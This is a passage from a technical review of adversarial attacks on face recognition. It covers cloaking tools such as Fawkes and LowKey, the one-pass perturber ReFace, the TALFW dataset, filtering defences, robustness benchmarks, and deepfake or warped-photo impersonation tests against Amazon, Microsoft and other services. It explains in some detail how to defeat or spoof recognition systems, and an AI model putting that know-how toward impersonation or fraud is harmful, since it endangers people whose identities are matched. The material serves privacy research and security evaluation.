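*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) is designed to prevent a company from collecting people's photographs from the web, building a gallery from them and later using it to identify someone in a picture from a street camera. The person cannot alter the camera's picture (the probe) but can alter what they post, so Fawkes adds a perturbation, called a cloak, to the photographs that may end up in the gallery.

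Fawkes does not simply maximise the distance from the original embedding. It picks another person whose face has a very different embedding, and moves each photograph towards a photograph x_T of that person:

minimise D(f(x_T), f(x + δ)) over δ, subject to |δ| < ρ.

In the Fawkes paper's example, Gwyneth Paltrow is the user and Patrick Dempsey is the target. Having a target speeds up the search and avoids extreme embeddings that the company might notice. Fawkes limits how much the visible structure of the altered image can differ from the original, and most of the paper's tests set this limit, ρ, to 0.007.

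If the company trains a classifier on the cloaked photographs, it learns to associate the user's name with the wrong region of embedding space. A clean photograph of the user falls outside that region, so the classifier labels it as someone else whose photographs lie closer. This works only if the classifier also covers other people. In the group's own experiments, cloaks protected the user 68% of the time when the classifier covered only two people, and more than 99% of the time when it covered more than six.

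Cloaks computed on one network moved embeddings much less on another. To improve transfer, the researchers first trained the network used to compute the cloaks on perturbed photographs, which makes it less sensitive to small changes. A perturbation that misleads such a network has to rely on patterns that other face recognition networks also use. These "robust" cloaks protected users at least 95% of the time across the four networks in the study.

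For the commercial test, the group used 82 photographs of one of the paper's co-authors. They uploaded 50 as the gallery and used the other 32, unaltered, as probes. The table shows the share of probes that each service failed to identify as the co-author.

| Service | No cloak | Normal cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
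| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 34% for Rekognition corresponds to 11 of the 32 probes. Even if the probes were independent, a result of 32 out of 32 would be compatible with a true recognition rate of up to about 9%. They were not independent, because all of them showed the same person, so the result is weak evidence of how often Fawkes would protect someone else.

### LowKey, 2021

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, also altered gallery photographs, but they designed their tool around the steps that a commercial service performs before recognition. Let A(x) be the result of detecting the face in photograph x, aligning it and resizing it to 112 by 112 pixels, and let G be a slight blur. For an altered photograph x′ and a surrogate f, LowKey tries to increase

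‖f(A(x)) − f(A(x′))‖² + ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(G(x′)))‖².

The first term in LowKey's objective moves the embedding of the altered face away from that of the original. The second moves the embedding of a blurred copy of the altered face away too, so the tool cannot rely on fine detail that blurring would remove. LowKey averages the result over four surrogate models, up to a scaling factor, and subtracts a penalty for visible differences. Because it penalizes these differences instead of capping them, it can change some photographs much more than others.

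Because of A's position in the formula, the software computes how each pixel of the full photograph affects the small, aligned face that reaches the surrogate, and adjusts the full photograph accordingly. Face-Off instead computes its perturbation on the small face and enlarges it afterwards, so a service that shrinks the face differently may blur or distort the perturbation.

The researchers tested LowKey on FaceScrub, which has more than 100,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. They set aside a tenth of each person's photographs as probes and put the rest in the gallery. For 100 randomly chosen people, they altered every gallery photograph. On Rekognition, they also added a million photographs of other people to make the search harder. They left these out on Azure because, they said, the service updates its model using the gallery and requires each picture to be labeled with the person's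 identity.

The table shows how often the services recognised the 100 people. Rank-50 accuracy is the share of searches in which a photograph of the right person is among the 50 closest matches in the gallery. This measure is relevant to police who look through a list of candidates.

| Service and measure | Unaltered gallery | Gallery altered with Fawkes | Gallery altered with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
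| Azure, rank 1 | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |
| Rekognition, rank 1 | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Rekognition, rank 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |

Saving the LowKey photographs as JPEG files barely weakened their protection. Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy rose to 3.8% and Azure's rank-1 accuracy to 0.2%. Making the alterations modestly less visible weakened the protection more. When the researchers raised the penalty for visible differences from 0.05 to 0.08, Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy rose to 17.2%.

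The figures below 1% do not apply to full-size photographs. In a smaller test with 10 people, the researchers altered large gallery images and varied the number of optimisation steps. After 10 steps, Rekognition still ranked the right person first for 63% of probes and Azure for 75.5%. After 50 steps, Azure recognised nobody, but Rekognition ranked the right person first for 11% of probes and within the first 50 for 32.5%. The researchers attributed the weaker protection to the services' detection, alignment and rescaling, which affect large images more. They advised users to protect smaller versions of their pictures.

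Both LowKey and Fawkes visibly changed photos at the settings in this study. Fawkes sometimes added lines on the nose or something like a moustache, while LowKey altered skin texture and added spots. Cherepanova and colleagues suggested that it may be impossible to mislead the best recognition systems without visible changes.

### What each test counted as protection

The three sets of results answer different questions, as the table shows.

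| Tool | Altered photographs | What counted as success | Treatment of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-Off | The photograph being checked | Confidence below 0.5, or the right person missing from the top three | Runs before the perturbation is computed |
| Fawkes | 50 gallery photographs of one person | The service does not identify the person | Absent from the objective |
| LowKey | All gallery photographs of 100 people | The right person is not ranked first, or not in the first 50 | Included in the objective |

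When a service compares two photographs, it makes little difference which one is altered, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. In a search it matters a great deal, because someone who alters the gallery has to keep the probe from matching any of several photographs, while someone who alters the probe has to mislead the service about only one. A single unaltered gallery photograph may be enough for a match. LowKey's test on full-size photographs fits this explanation. Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy was 32.5% with about 17 altered gallery photographs per person and 11% with five.

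The different definitions of success may also help explain why Fawkes protected its co-author completely in one test and did so little in the other. According to Cherepanova and colleagues, the gallery in the original test contained only the 50 cloaked photographs. If so, a probe had nobody else to match, and a failure on Rekognition meant the score stayed below the threshold. LowKey's test measured whether the right person ranked first, regardless of the threshold. Suppose a cloak lowers the similarity between two photographs of the same person from 95 to 45, while the most similar stranger scores 30. With a threshold of 50, the cloak prevents a match, but the right person still ranks first.

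This cannot be the whole explanation, because the tests also used different people and possibly different versions of Fawkes. Cherepanova and colleagues used the strongest setting in the published code, but that code may not have matched the robust cloaks in the Fawkes paper.

A low recognition rate in the gallery tests may also partly reflect faces that the service failed to detect in the altered gallery photographs, although the tools were not designed to prevent detection. Face-Off's two-photograph test avoids this problem because a service must find both faces before it can return a similarity score.

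### Why a cloak works on one service and fails on another

The most likely explanation is that some services' networks resemble a given surrogate more closely than others do. Outsiders cannot check this for a commercial model, but Cherepanova and colleagues tested it on eight networks of their own. They computed perturbations on one network, which had an IR or ResNet design and was trained with ArcFace or CosFace loss, and measured the rank-50 accuracy of the others.

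Perturbations computed on a 50-layer IR network trained with ArcFace reduced that network's accuracy to 0.4%. A network with the same design but trained with CosFace still recognised 22.2% of the probes, a 50-layer ResNet with ArcFace recognised 33.6%, and a 152-layer ResNet with CosFace recognised 53%. All of these networks were trained on the same photographs, so a commercial network trained on different data could differ even more from the surrogate used to compute the perturbations. Perturbations computed on four surrogates together worked much better, reducing accuracy to 5.5% or less on all eight networks tested. The use of several surrogates probably explains much of LowKey's success on Rekognition and Azure.

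The same reasoning casts doubt on Shan and colleagues' inference that the Face++ model was extremely robust to perturbations. They based it on the failure of normal cloaks, but robust cloaks, computed on a hardened version of the same surrogate, succeeded every time. Face++ was evidently insensitive to patterns specific to the original surrogate, which is a much narrower property than robustness.

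Shan and colleagues attributed the difference between Azure and Rekognition to how each service uses the gallery. Azure had a training step, so they inferred that Microsoft trained a model on the customer's photographs. Rekognition only compared similarity scores, and Fawkes was not designed for that. LowKey's larger test gives this explanation little support, because Fawkes lowered rank-1 accuracy there by almost the same amount on Rekognition (16.2 percentage points) and Azure (16.3).

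Image processing and match thresholds can also produce differences between services. With LowKey's strongest perturbations on full-size photographs, Azure's accuracy was zero and Rekognition's was 11%, although the two had been almost equally vulnerable with smaller images.

### The fixed-photograph objection

Once a company has downloaded a cloaked photograph, the person who posted it cannot change that copy, and the company can analyse it again with every new model. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that this makes tools such as Fawkes and LowKey incapable of lasting protection. A cloak has to defeat every model that anyone builds while the person still looks roughly the same, because the company needs only one model that resists the cloaks already in its archive.

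The group tested two ways a company could exploit this advantage. They used photographs from FaceScrub and ran the tests on public and specially trained networks, not commercial services. Twenty people took turns as the user, with all of that person's gallery photographs cloaked and all of their probes clean.

In the first approach, the company waits for better networks. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on the network it used as its surrogate. Version 1.0, from April 2021, raised the error rate to 100% on its new surrogate and also worked on several other established networks, but it failed on MagFace, a recognition network published a month earlier. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that the researchers had adapted to faces. CLIP and LowKey both appeared in January 2021.

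In the second approach, a company runs public photographs through Fawkes or LowKey and trains its network to give the clean and cloaked versions of each face similar embeddings. The researchers did this with half the people in FaceScrub. Before the training, the tools had raised the network's error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. Afterwards, the network recognised people who had cloaked their photographs as reliably as everyone else. A separate network could detect cloaked photographs with 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall.

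The photographs in these experiments were already aligned and only one person at a time used a cloak, which favoured the company. But the experiments also favoured the user, because real people rarely manage to cloak every picture of themselves. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked gallery photograph could greatly reduce the protection. Shan and colleagues had earlier reported that Fawkes's success rate fell below 39% when more than 15% of a person's photographs were uncloaked.

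The Fawkes team had answered an early form of the objection in 2020. The head of Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of web photographs, said it was too late for such tools and that his company could use Fawkes to improve its model. In the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, Ben Zhao, one of the professors behind Fawkes, replied that training on cloaked photographs would corrupt the model because the company would not know which ones were cloaked. He also expected a person's cloaked photographs to outnumber the older uncloaked ones over time.

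The 2021 experiments undermine both replies. A company that can make its own cloaked examples with the public tool does not need to know which photographs in its archive are cloaked. It also does not need a majority of clean photographs. It could even match new pictures only against those posted before the first cloaking tools appeared.

Emily Wenger and Shawn Shan, who led the work on Fawkes, later defended it more modestly in the Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper. They accepted that there would always be a new model that could overcome their latest cloak, but said, "We're increasing the costs for an attacker." The Fawkes paper had also acknowledged that the tool was not future-proof.

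How much of a burden the tools impose depends on the company. One that never updates its model or never considers cloaking may keep failing to recognise these users. For a company that does respond, the burden appears small. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues kept the accuracy of MagFace by using a more robust network only when MagFace was unsure of a match, and fewer than 2% of clean photographs needed the second network. Face-Off's experiment with adversarial training had suggested that robustness reduces accuracy on clean photographs, but that defence has to withstand perturbations computed against the improved network itself, whereas a cloak is fixed once the photograph is published.

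Face-Off's photographs still worked after two years, but Fawkes at one point stopped working on Azure. NDTV quoted Wenger as saying that the service "suddenly somehow became robust to cloaked images that we had generated" and reported that her team did not know why. The team updated Fawkes, and it worked on Azure again. The release notes for version 1.0, reproduced in Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), list newer surrogates and random selection among them.

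Wenger described this as a cat-and-mouse arms race, but an update helps only with photographs that people have not yet posted. In one experiment, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked half of a user's photographs with the original Fawkes and half with version 1.0. Version 1.0 alone had completely defeated the network, but with this mix the network made errors on only 6% of probes, because the photographs cloaked with the original Fawkes gave it enough to recognise the person.

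Radiya-Dixit and colleagues distinguish this problem from evasion, in which people alter the probe image and can respond to the latest model each time. They classify Face-Off as an evasion tool, which is right for a photograph that a service checks once and discards. But a social network usually keeps the photograph and can run a new model on it years later, so the objection also applies to Face-Off's intended use.

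## The same perturbed faces sent to several services

The tests of photo-protection tools differed on which service was easiest to mislead, partly because each group measured success differently. Two other sets of altered faces allow a fairer comparison, because researchers sent the same images to several services and scored the results the same way. One set comes from ReFace, a fast method of altering faces that its developers tested on Amazon and Microsoft Azure. The other is TALFW, a public collection of altered photographs that two groups have sent to Amazon, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and Face++.

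### ReFace: a perturbation in one pass

Face-Off, Fawkes and LowKey solve a new optimisation problem for every photograph. Hussain and colleagues put the time this takes at 32 seconds per image for LowKey and between 6 and 373 seconds for Face-Off. They did the slow work in advance instead, by training a network N that takes a photograph x and computes the perturbation directly:

x′ = clip(x + ε · tanh(N(x))).

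The function tanh returns values between −1 and 1, so no value in the image can change by more than ε, which was 0.03 in the main tests. Clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. N learned to move each altered face's embedding away from the original's, much as Face-Off does for a single photograph. Training took 500,000 steps of 32 photographs each, but afterwards N alters a new face in one pass.

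The ReFace paper claims a 10,000-fold speed-up over PGD, the step-by-step method that Face-Off also used, but its table of timings shows smaller speed-ups. On a graphics processor, ReFace took 2.83 milliseconds per image and PGD took 3.73 seconds, so ReFace was about 1,300 times faster. On an ordinary processor, it was about 6,400 times faster. ReFace is fast enough on either processor to alter pictures as someone uploads them.

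ReFace's perturbations also transferred better than PGD's at the same size limit, probably because N has to work for every face and so cannot exploit the peculiarities of one photograph. Using more surrogates improved transfer as well. When the group trained N against a single ResNet, an Inception network, which has a different design, still ranked the right person first for 43.5% of altered probes. Training against six ResNets reduced this to 5.3%, although the six differed only in their random starting weights. For the commercial test, the group trained N against six ResNets and four Inception networks.

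### What Amazon and Azure returned

For verification, the group sent each service 500 matching and 500 non-matching pairs. For identification, they built an Amazon gallery with one photograph of each of 500 people and searched it with a different photograph of each person. The table's second row is calculated from the first and third, and the other figures come from the paper.

| | Amazon, unaltered | Amazon, altered | Azure, unaltered | Azure, altered |
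|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs accepted (recall) | 91.0% | 30.2% | 83.0% | 2.1% |
| Non-matching pairs rejected | 100% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Verification accuracy | 95.5% | 64.7% | 91.0% | 50.1% |
| Rank-1 identification | 82.0% | 16.4% | not tested | not tested |

The paper's abstract reports that Azure's accuracy fell from 91% to 50.1%, which greatly understates the loss of recognition. The 50.1% is the average of Azure's 2.1% success rate at recognising people in the altered photographs and its 98.1% success rate at rejecting strangers. Recall fell by 81 points on Azure and 61 on Amazon, while accuracy fell by 41 and 31.

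The altered images also produced about four more false matches on each service. With 500 non-matching pairs, that increase is too small to tell whether the perturbations sometimes make a service match a face to a stranger's.

Amazon's identification result looks less extreme than Azure's verification result. Rekognition still identified 82 of the 500 altered faces correctly (16.4%), when guessing would give one, so the altered faces kept some information about identity. Its 82.0% for unaltered photographs is below the 93.7% it reached in LowKey's test, even though LowKey's gallery contained a million extra photographs. This gallery had only one picture of each person, whereas LowKey's had many, so one poor match was enough for a failure.

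The experiment provides little evidence about detection. Hussain and colleagues did not attack detection, and they used photographs that the makers of the datasets had already cropped to the face. The services would still have had to find a face in each crop, but the paper does not report how often they failed. A missed face could have counted as a rejected pair. Azure's 2.1% suggests that the group may instead have dropped some pairs, perhaps ones in which Azure found no face, because 10 of 500 pairs would be 2.0% and 11 would be 2.2%. The paper doesn't mention dropping any.

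The match threshold is uncertain too. The paper gives 0.5 as the default for both services, which agrees with Microsoft's documentation for Azure's Verify call. Amazon scores similarity from 0 to 100, so 0.5 presumably means 50, but the paper cites no evidence that 50 was Amazon's default. A lenient threshold may partly explain Amazon's apparent advantage over Azure. The paper also omits the date of the queries and the version of Azure's recognition model.

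### How TALFW attacks both kinds of pair

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is a standard collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. Its usual verification test has 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs. Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, altered 4,069 of the photographs to create TALFW and kept the same list of pairs, so anyone who can run the LFW test can also run it on TALFW and compare the two scores.

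The perturbations were made with DFANet, which gets some of the benefit of many surrogates from one. At every step of the optimisation, DFANet randomly switches off some of the outputs of the surrogate's layers (10% for a ResNet), so each step uses a slightly different network. Over up to 1,500 steps, the perturbation has to work on many of these variants. If too few outputs are off, the variants are nearly identical. If too many are off, the surrogate can no longer recognise faces, and the directions it gives for adjusting the perturbation are useless.

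Zhong and Deng measured how much DFANet, which switches off outputs, helped make faces match chosen strangers when each pixel value could change by at most 10 levels out of 255. In the hardest case, between two networks trained on different photographs, it raised the success rate from 5.0% to 25.8%. The gain was smaller, from 50.2% to 64.0%, when two other techniques for improving transfer were already in use. On Face++, with three surrogates combined and a threshold that Face++ associates with one false match in 1,000, DFANet raised the rate from 83.6% to 88.4%, so most of the success there came from other techniques.

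The perturbations in TALFW lower the similarity scores of same-person pairs and raise those of different-person pairs, so a perfect attack would reduce accuracy to 0%. ReFace only tries to prevent matches, so it can hardly reduce accuracy below 50%. Amazon's 64.7% under ReFace and its 69.3% on TALFW therefore measure different things.

| Service | Accuracy on LFW | Accuracy on TALFW |
|---|---|---|
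| Amazon | 99.5% | 69.3% |
| Microsoft | 98.1% | 70.9% |
| Baidu | 97.7% | 72.1% |
| Face++ | 97.0% | 73.9% |
| All four combined | 99.7% | 72.3% |

The ranking of the four services on altered photographs is the exact reverse of their ranking on clean ones, so higher accuracy on clean photographs did not mean higher accuracy on altered ones. But with only four services, and TALFW scores within five points of one another, the results are weak evidence that greater accuracy reduces robustness. Amazon's network may simply resemble Zhong and Deng's surrogates more closely than Face++'s does.

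The four services combined performed slightly better than the best single service on clean photographs, but worse than Face++ alone on altered ones. Combining services helps when they make different mistakes, so these must have failed on many of the same pairs. That would be expected, because Zhong and Deng designed the perturbations to work on any network. Using a second vendor would not have given a customer much protection.

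Zhong and Deng called each service once per pair and used no feedback from it. They sent whole photographs of 250 by 250 pixels, so each service had to detect and align the faces itself. They had computed the perturbation on the aligned face, then reversed the alignment to fit it back into the original photograph. They report that the changes did not affect the accuracy or reliability of face detection, but the detector they name is MTCNN, which is public, and they give no detection figures for the commercial services.

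### Filtering out the perturbation

A vendor could respond to perturbed images by retraining its recognition network or by cleaning photographs before the network processes them. Zhong and Deng compared both defenses on an open network trained with ArcFace loss, choosing settings that kept its accuracy on unperturbed LFW photographs above 99%.

| Defence | LFW | TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 54.2% |
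| Strong JPEG compression | 99.6% | 73.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 99.6% | 78.0% |
| Adversarial training | 99.6% | 82.2% |

Blurring recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by only a fifth of a point. Hosseini and colleagues suggested in 2017 that filtering might work against adversarial perturbations as well as random noise, and it was partly effective on this test set.

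Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition*, built a more selective filter and tested it on the four commercial services. They started from the observation that recognition networks tolerate some changes much better than others. Random noise of a fixed strength altered the similarity of two faces far more when it fell on some parts of the face than on others. A filter could therefore work without restoring the original picture exactly, as long as the network tolerated whatever perturbation remained.

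The filter relies on principal component analysis, a standard way of describing images as combinations of patterns. From 5,000 clean photographs, the software computes an average face m and a ranked list of patterns in which faces differ from it. One can then rebuild a new photograph x from a selection of these patterns, which form the columns of a matrix B:

x′ = BBᵀ(x − m) + m.

Anything in the photograph that cannot be built from the selected patterns disappears, including much of the perturbation. Choosing how many patterns to keep is difficult. With the first 200, the rebuilt faces lost so much detail that the error rate on clean photographs rose from 0.4% to 9.1%. With the first 2,000, the clean error rate was only 0.5%, but much of the perturbation remained.

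Ren and colleagues therefore trained a network to choose which of the first 2,500 patterns to use for each photograph. Its reward increased as the rebuilt face got closer to the clean original and as the network used fewer patterns. The training images contained random noise but no adversarial perturbations, so the filter could not specialise in a particular attack. The filter processes only the picture, so the group could place it in front of a commercial service without access to the service's network.

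The next table gives the results on TALFW. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate equals the false non-match rate.

| Service | Equal error rate, no filter | Equal error rate, filter | Same-person pairs accepted, no filter | Same-person pairs accepted, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.9% | 5.8% | 10.2% | 85.8% |
| Microsoft | 31.7% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 65.4% |
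| Baidu | 32.0% | 10.9% | 11.2% | 64.9% |
| Face++ | 28.3% | 10.1% | 11.6% | 63.8% |

The last two columns use a threshold at which 1% of different-person pairs match. Without the filter, the services accepted between about one in ten and one in eight same-person pairs. With it, three of them accepted about two in three, and Amazon accepted about six in seven. At a false match rate of 0.1%, Amazon accepted 69% with the filter and the others accepted 40% to 44%. At a bank or border post using that stricter threshold, most of the services would still have rejected the majority of these people.

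These thresholds come from the altered pairs, in which the software gives strangers unusually high similarity scores. A threshold that a vendor sets on ordinary photographs would probably be lower, and would produce more false matches and fewer false non-matches than the table implies.

The unfiltered results are a few points worse than those from 2020, but the choice of threshold may explain the difference even if the services had not changed. When a test has equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, accuracy at the equal-error threshold is 100% minus the equal error rate, and another threshold may give higher accuracy.

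The filter makes recognition less accurate on clean photographs, though Ren and colleagues measured this on the open ArcFace network, not on the services. ArcFace's equal error rate on LFW rose from 0.44% to 1.95%. On a dataset with many side-on faces, it rose from 3.3% to 20.3% when the filter used patterns computed from LFW, whose faces are mostly frontal. TALFW consists of LFW photographs, so it suits the filter unusually well. A vendor whose customers send pictures from security cameras would have to compute new patterns and might still lose accuracy.

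The two groups disagree about adversarial training. Zhong and Deng found that it raised accuracy on TALFW by 28 points, while Ren and colleagues found that it improved the equal error rate by only 0.3 points and concluded that it generalises poorly to unfamiliar attacks. The difference may lie in the training images. Zhong and Deng trained on perturbations that shift embeddings, the kind found in TALFW. Ren and colleagues used a gradient-sign method that apparently targets identity labels, and Zhong and Deng had found label-based perturbations much less transferable. So adversarial training can work on TALFW if the training attack resembles the one used to create the dataset, which still limits how well the method generalises, but less severely than Ren and colleagues concluded.

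### Attackers who know about the filter

Zhong and Deng published TALFW two years before the filter existed, so its images could not have been designed to get past the filter. Ren and colleagues call this an offline test. In their online test, the attacker knows the defence and optimises the perturbation against the filter and the recognition network together. They consider the online test more realistic, but they ran it on open networks, not on the four services.

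On ArcFace and LFW, the filter performed as follows against PGD:

| Test | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| No filter | 99.7% |
| Filter, attacker unaware of it | 29.8% |
| Filter, attacker aware of it | 63.3% |
| Filter, attacker aware of it, 100 steps | 88.4% |

An equal error rate above 50% means that the network gets most pairs wrong, tending to score strangers higher than two photographs of the same person. An attacker who knew about the filter and used more steps could therefore defeat it on most pairs. The filter still did better than the other defences tested, which had equal error rates between 88% and 99% against an attacker who knew about them and used the standard version of PGD. It also worked well against computed stickers that the group added digitally to the foreheads in existing photographs. Stickers designed with knowledge of the filter caused errors for 7.2% of faces, compared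 with 74.4% without a defence.

An attacker facing a commercial service would be in a weaker position than in these online tests, because they would have to craft the perturbation on a surrogate model with the filter in front of it, and the result might not transfer. Nobody has reported that experiment for the four services. LowKey gives some reason to expect it to work, because its objective includes a blurred copy of the face to account for blurring. The drop in equal error rate from about 31% to 9%, averaged over the four services, is best read as the filter's benefit against people who use old images or do not know how the vendor processes their pictures.

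### RobFace and the 2025 challenge

TALFW is convenient because it is a fixed set of images, which a tester can submit to a service without a surrogate model, optimisation or any knowledge of attacks. Two projects from 2025 extended this idea to more than one kind of perturbation.

*A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) describes RobFace, a collection of images grouped by the kind and strength of change. Besides small perturbations of every pixel, it covers patches, glasses, face masks, lens distortion, lighting, head pose and ageing. One group has 2,334 test cases with glasses that cover at most 5% of the image. A system's score for a group is the share of cases it gets right.

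After generating candidate images, they selected a combination whose scores correlate with the results of much slower methods, such as running PGD against each system from scratch. They checked the correlation on systems not used in the selection. By their account, the scores agree with the slower methods and take less than 1/200 of the time. The correlation lets a buyer rank two systems, but a score of 80% does not mean that a determined attacker would fail 80% of the time, because another perturbation of the same size, absent from the collection, might work on any of the faces that the system got right.

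The second project was a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) gave teams images altered with ten methods, then tested the teams' own systems, not commercial services, on a private set altered with four. They describe the four methods as unseen, but one, PI-FGSM, was also among the ten.

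In one track, teams had to tell altered images from clean ones. The winner missed 0.2% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean ones. If one upload in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 35 false alarms for each attack it caught. In the other track, teams had to keep recognising people despite the changes. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the two best teams.

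| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging, grid of black lines | 71% | 73% |
| Dodging, changes to the largest bits of each value | 82% | 100% |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 41% | 28% |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14% | 21% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 20% | 14% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6% | 11% |

The first two attacks did the most harm, although they are not optimised against a network and people can easily see them. A system can evidently resist subtle computed perturbations and still fail on crude damage that its designers did not expect.

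Team-Roma won with an ordinary recognition network and a Gaussian blur, ahead of Gradient Ascent's image-restoration network. Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur, but they give no results for Team-Roma's network without it, and that network also had a much lower equal error rate on clean photographs than Gradient Ascent's (4.1% compared with 12.9%). The restoration network was better at preventing dodging against PI-FGSM. Tremoço and colleagues also state that dodging was more damaging than impersonation for all teams. Their results support this for the top two teams' three submissions but not for the last-placed team, whose system was unreliable even on clean photographs.

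### Why a fixed set ages

A fixed set measures resistance to the attacks its makers knew and the surrogates they had, so it can make a defence look stronger than it is as attack methods improve. With Ren and colleagues' filter, ArcFace had an equal error rate of 12% on TALFW, but PGD raised it to 63% when the attacker took the filter into account.

Recognition networks also change. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that cloaks computed on older surrogates stopped working on newer networks, so photographs already posted lost their protection against them. The same effect can make a service look more robust than it is when testers reuse old images. A vendor that switches to a new network design may score higher on TALFW only because the network no longer resembles Zhong and Deng's surrogates, even though new perturbations of the same size would still defeat it.

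Developers can speed up this ageing by training on the test images or on others made in the same way. The IJCB organisers did not show the teams their final images or attack settings. Zhang and Sun offer the option of drawing a different version of RobFace from a secret random seed, so that developers can't prepare for the exact cases. Test images are harder to keep secret from cloud services, because testers have to upload them to the vendor. A new seed would replace images that a vendor has already seen, but candidates computed on the old surrogates would still become less relevant as networks change.

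An old set of perturbed images can still show how a service has changed. If a tester sends the same images to the same service a year apart, with the same settings, any difference in the scores comes from the service. A fall in accuracy means the service got worse on those images. A rise is harder to interpret, and the tester has to compute new perturbations to find out whether the service has become more robust.

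## Query-based and impersonation tests at the services' match thresholds

Photo-protection tools and ReFace are designed to stop a service from recognising someone. An impostor logging in to a bank needs the opposite error, a false match with an account holder. Since 2021, most researchers who tested impersonation on commercial services have used deepfakes or entirely generated faces, and only one group discussed here altered real photographs.

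### Why impersonation is harder than dodging

A dodging attack only has to move a photograph's embedding far enough from those of the person's other photographs, while an impersonation attack has to move it close to those of one particular person. If a network's embeddings have 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) gives 70° as the widest angle that many systems accept as a match. This is a cosine of 0.34, nearly eight standard deviations above the average, so a random direction would almost always succeed as a dodge and almost never as an impersonation. Real faces are more crowded together than random directions, so strangers match far more often than this calculation implies, but the imbalance remains.

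Matching any enrolled person is also much easier than matching a chosen one. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) describes a test that enrolled 5,000 people on both Rekognition and Azure, then searched for them using faces reconstructed from embeddings. Even the best reconstruction method led to the right person less than 5% of the time, while false positive rates reached 85%. Each search could return up to five people, which increased the chance of including a wrong one.

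Optimising the perturbation can make an otherwise unlikely match likely. Zhong and Deng's perturbed photographs matched chosen strangers on Face++ 88.4% of the time. The success rate of impersonation therefore depends on the threshold and on what the attacker can learn about the target's embedding.

### Deepfakes of celebrities, 2021

In *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?*, Tariq, Jeon and Woo (2021) sent about 16,200 deepfakes to the celebrity recognition functions of Amazon, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver. Celebrity recognition is identification against a gallery that the vendor supplies. The table shows how often Amazon and Microsoft named the intended celebrity and how often they named any celebrity.

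| Deepfake | Images | Amazon, intended | Microsoft, intended | Amazon, any | Microsoft, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking heads | 3,200 | 68.7% | 78.0% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Portraits animated with another person's movements | 2,176 | 47.5% | 58.3% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| Face swaps, research collection | 5,638 | 10.7% | 21.3% | 42.5% | 24.4% |
| Face swaps, collected online | 5,000 | 11.3% | 5.9% | 34.4% | 7.2% |
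| Blends of two celebrities | 180 | 13.9% | 19.0% | 42.2% | 21.2% |

The highest rates, 78.0% and 68.7%, come from talking heads, which animate pictures of the target. These images still show the target's face, so a service that names the target has recognised the person depicted, and has failed only if its customer expected it to reject fakes. A face swap is closer to the usual idea of impersonation because it puts the target's face on another person's body. Swaps succeeded only 5.9% to 21.3% of the time. Tariq and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how hard it is to make a good swap.

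Naver named the intended celebrity in at most 13.3% of images, but this does not make it robust. In every collection, it named some celebrity for at least 98.6% of the deepfakes, even when its confidence was low. The group also found that it favoured Asian, mostly Korean, celebrities.

An attack can also fail on most images and still succeed for most of the people it impersonates. Microsoft's service named the intended celebrity for only 21.3% of the face swaps in the research collection, but at least one swap worked for each of the 58 celebrities. The attacker had about 97 images of each celebrity to try.

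### Warped photographs, 2022

Kasichainula, Mansourifar and Shi (2022), in *RAF*, tested Rekognition's celebrity recognition with real photographs of celebrities. Their software moved parts of the face slightly, to raise the eyebrows, add a smile or stretch the nose, and sent the result to the service. If the service still gave the right name, the software changed the face further and tried again. In the main test, the software had to succeed in fewer than four queries.

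The group counted a missing name as dodging and any wrong name as impersonation, so the attacker did not choose whom to impersonate. With nose stretching, they recorded 184 dodges and 3 impersonations on celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection, and 147 dodges and 3 impersonations on photographs from CASIA-WebFace. They do not say how many photographs they took from either collection, so success rates cannot be calculated. For the other two changes, the paper lists as many impersonations as dodges on each collection (for example, 47 of each for smiles on CelebA), which may be a copying error.

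On 101 photographs the group collected itself, nose stretching produced 68 dodges and 26 impersonations. For this set, the group apparently counted confidence scores between 50% and 95% as dodging, so some of the 68 may be correct names returned with lower confidence. On all three collections, the group found impersonation much harder than dodging, even though any wrong name counted as impersonation.

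### Generated faces on CompareFaces, 2025

Three more recent studies come from overlapping teams at Hanyang University in Seoul, so they do not independently confirm one another. All three use generated faces and rely on the information that similarity scores give about an embedding's position. A single score gives little, but scores against many known faces narrow down the position, much as distances from several landmarks fix a point on a map.

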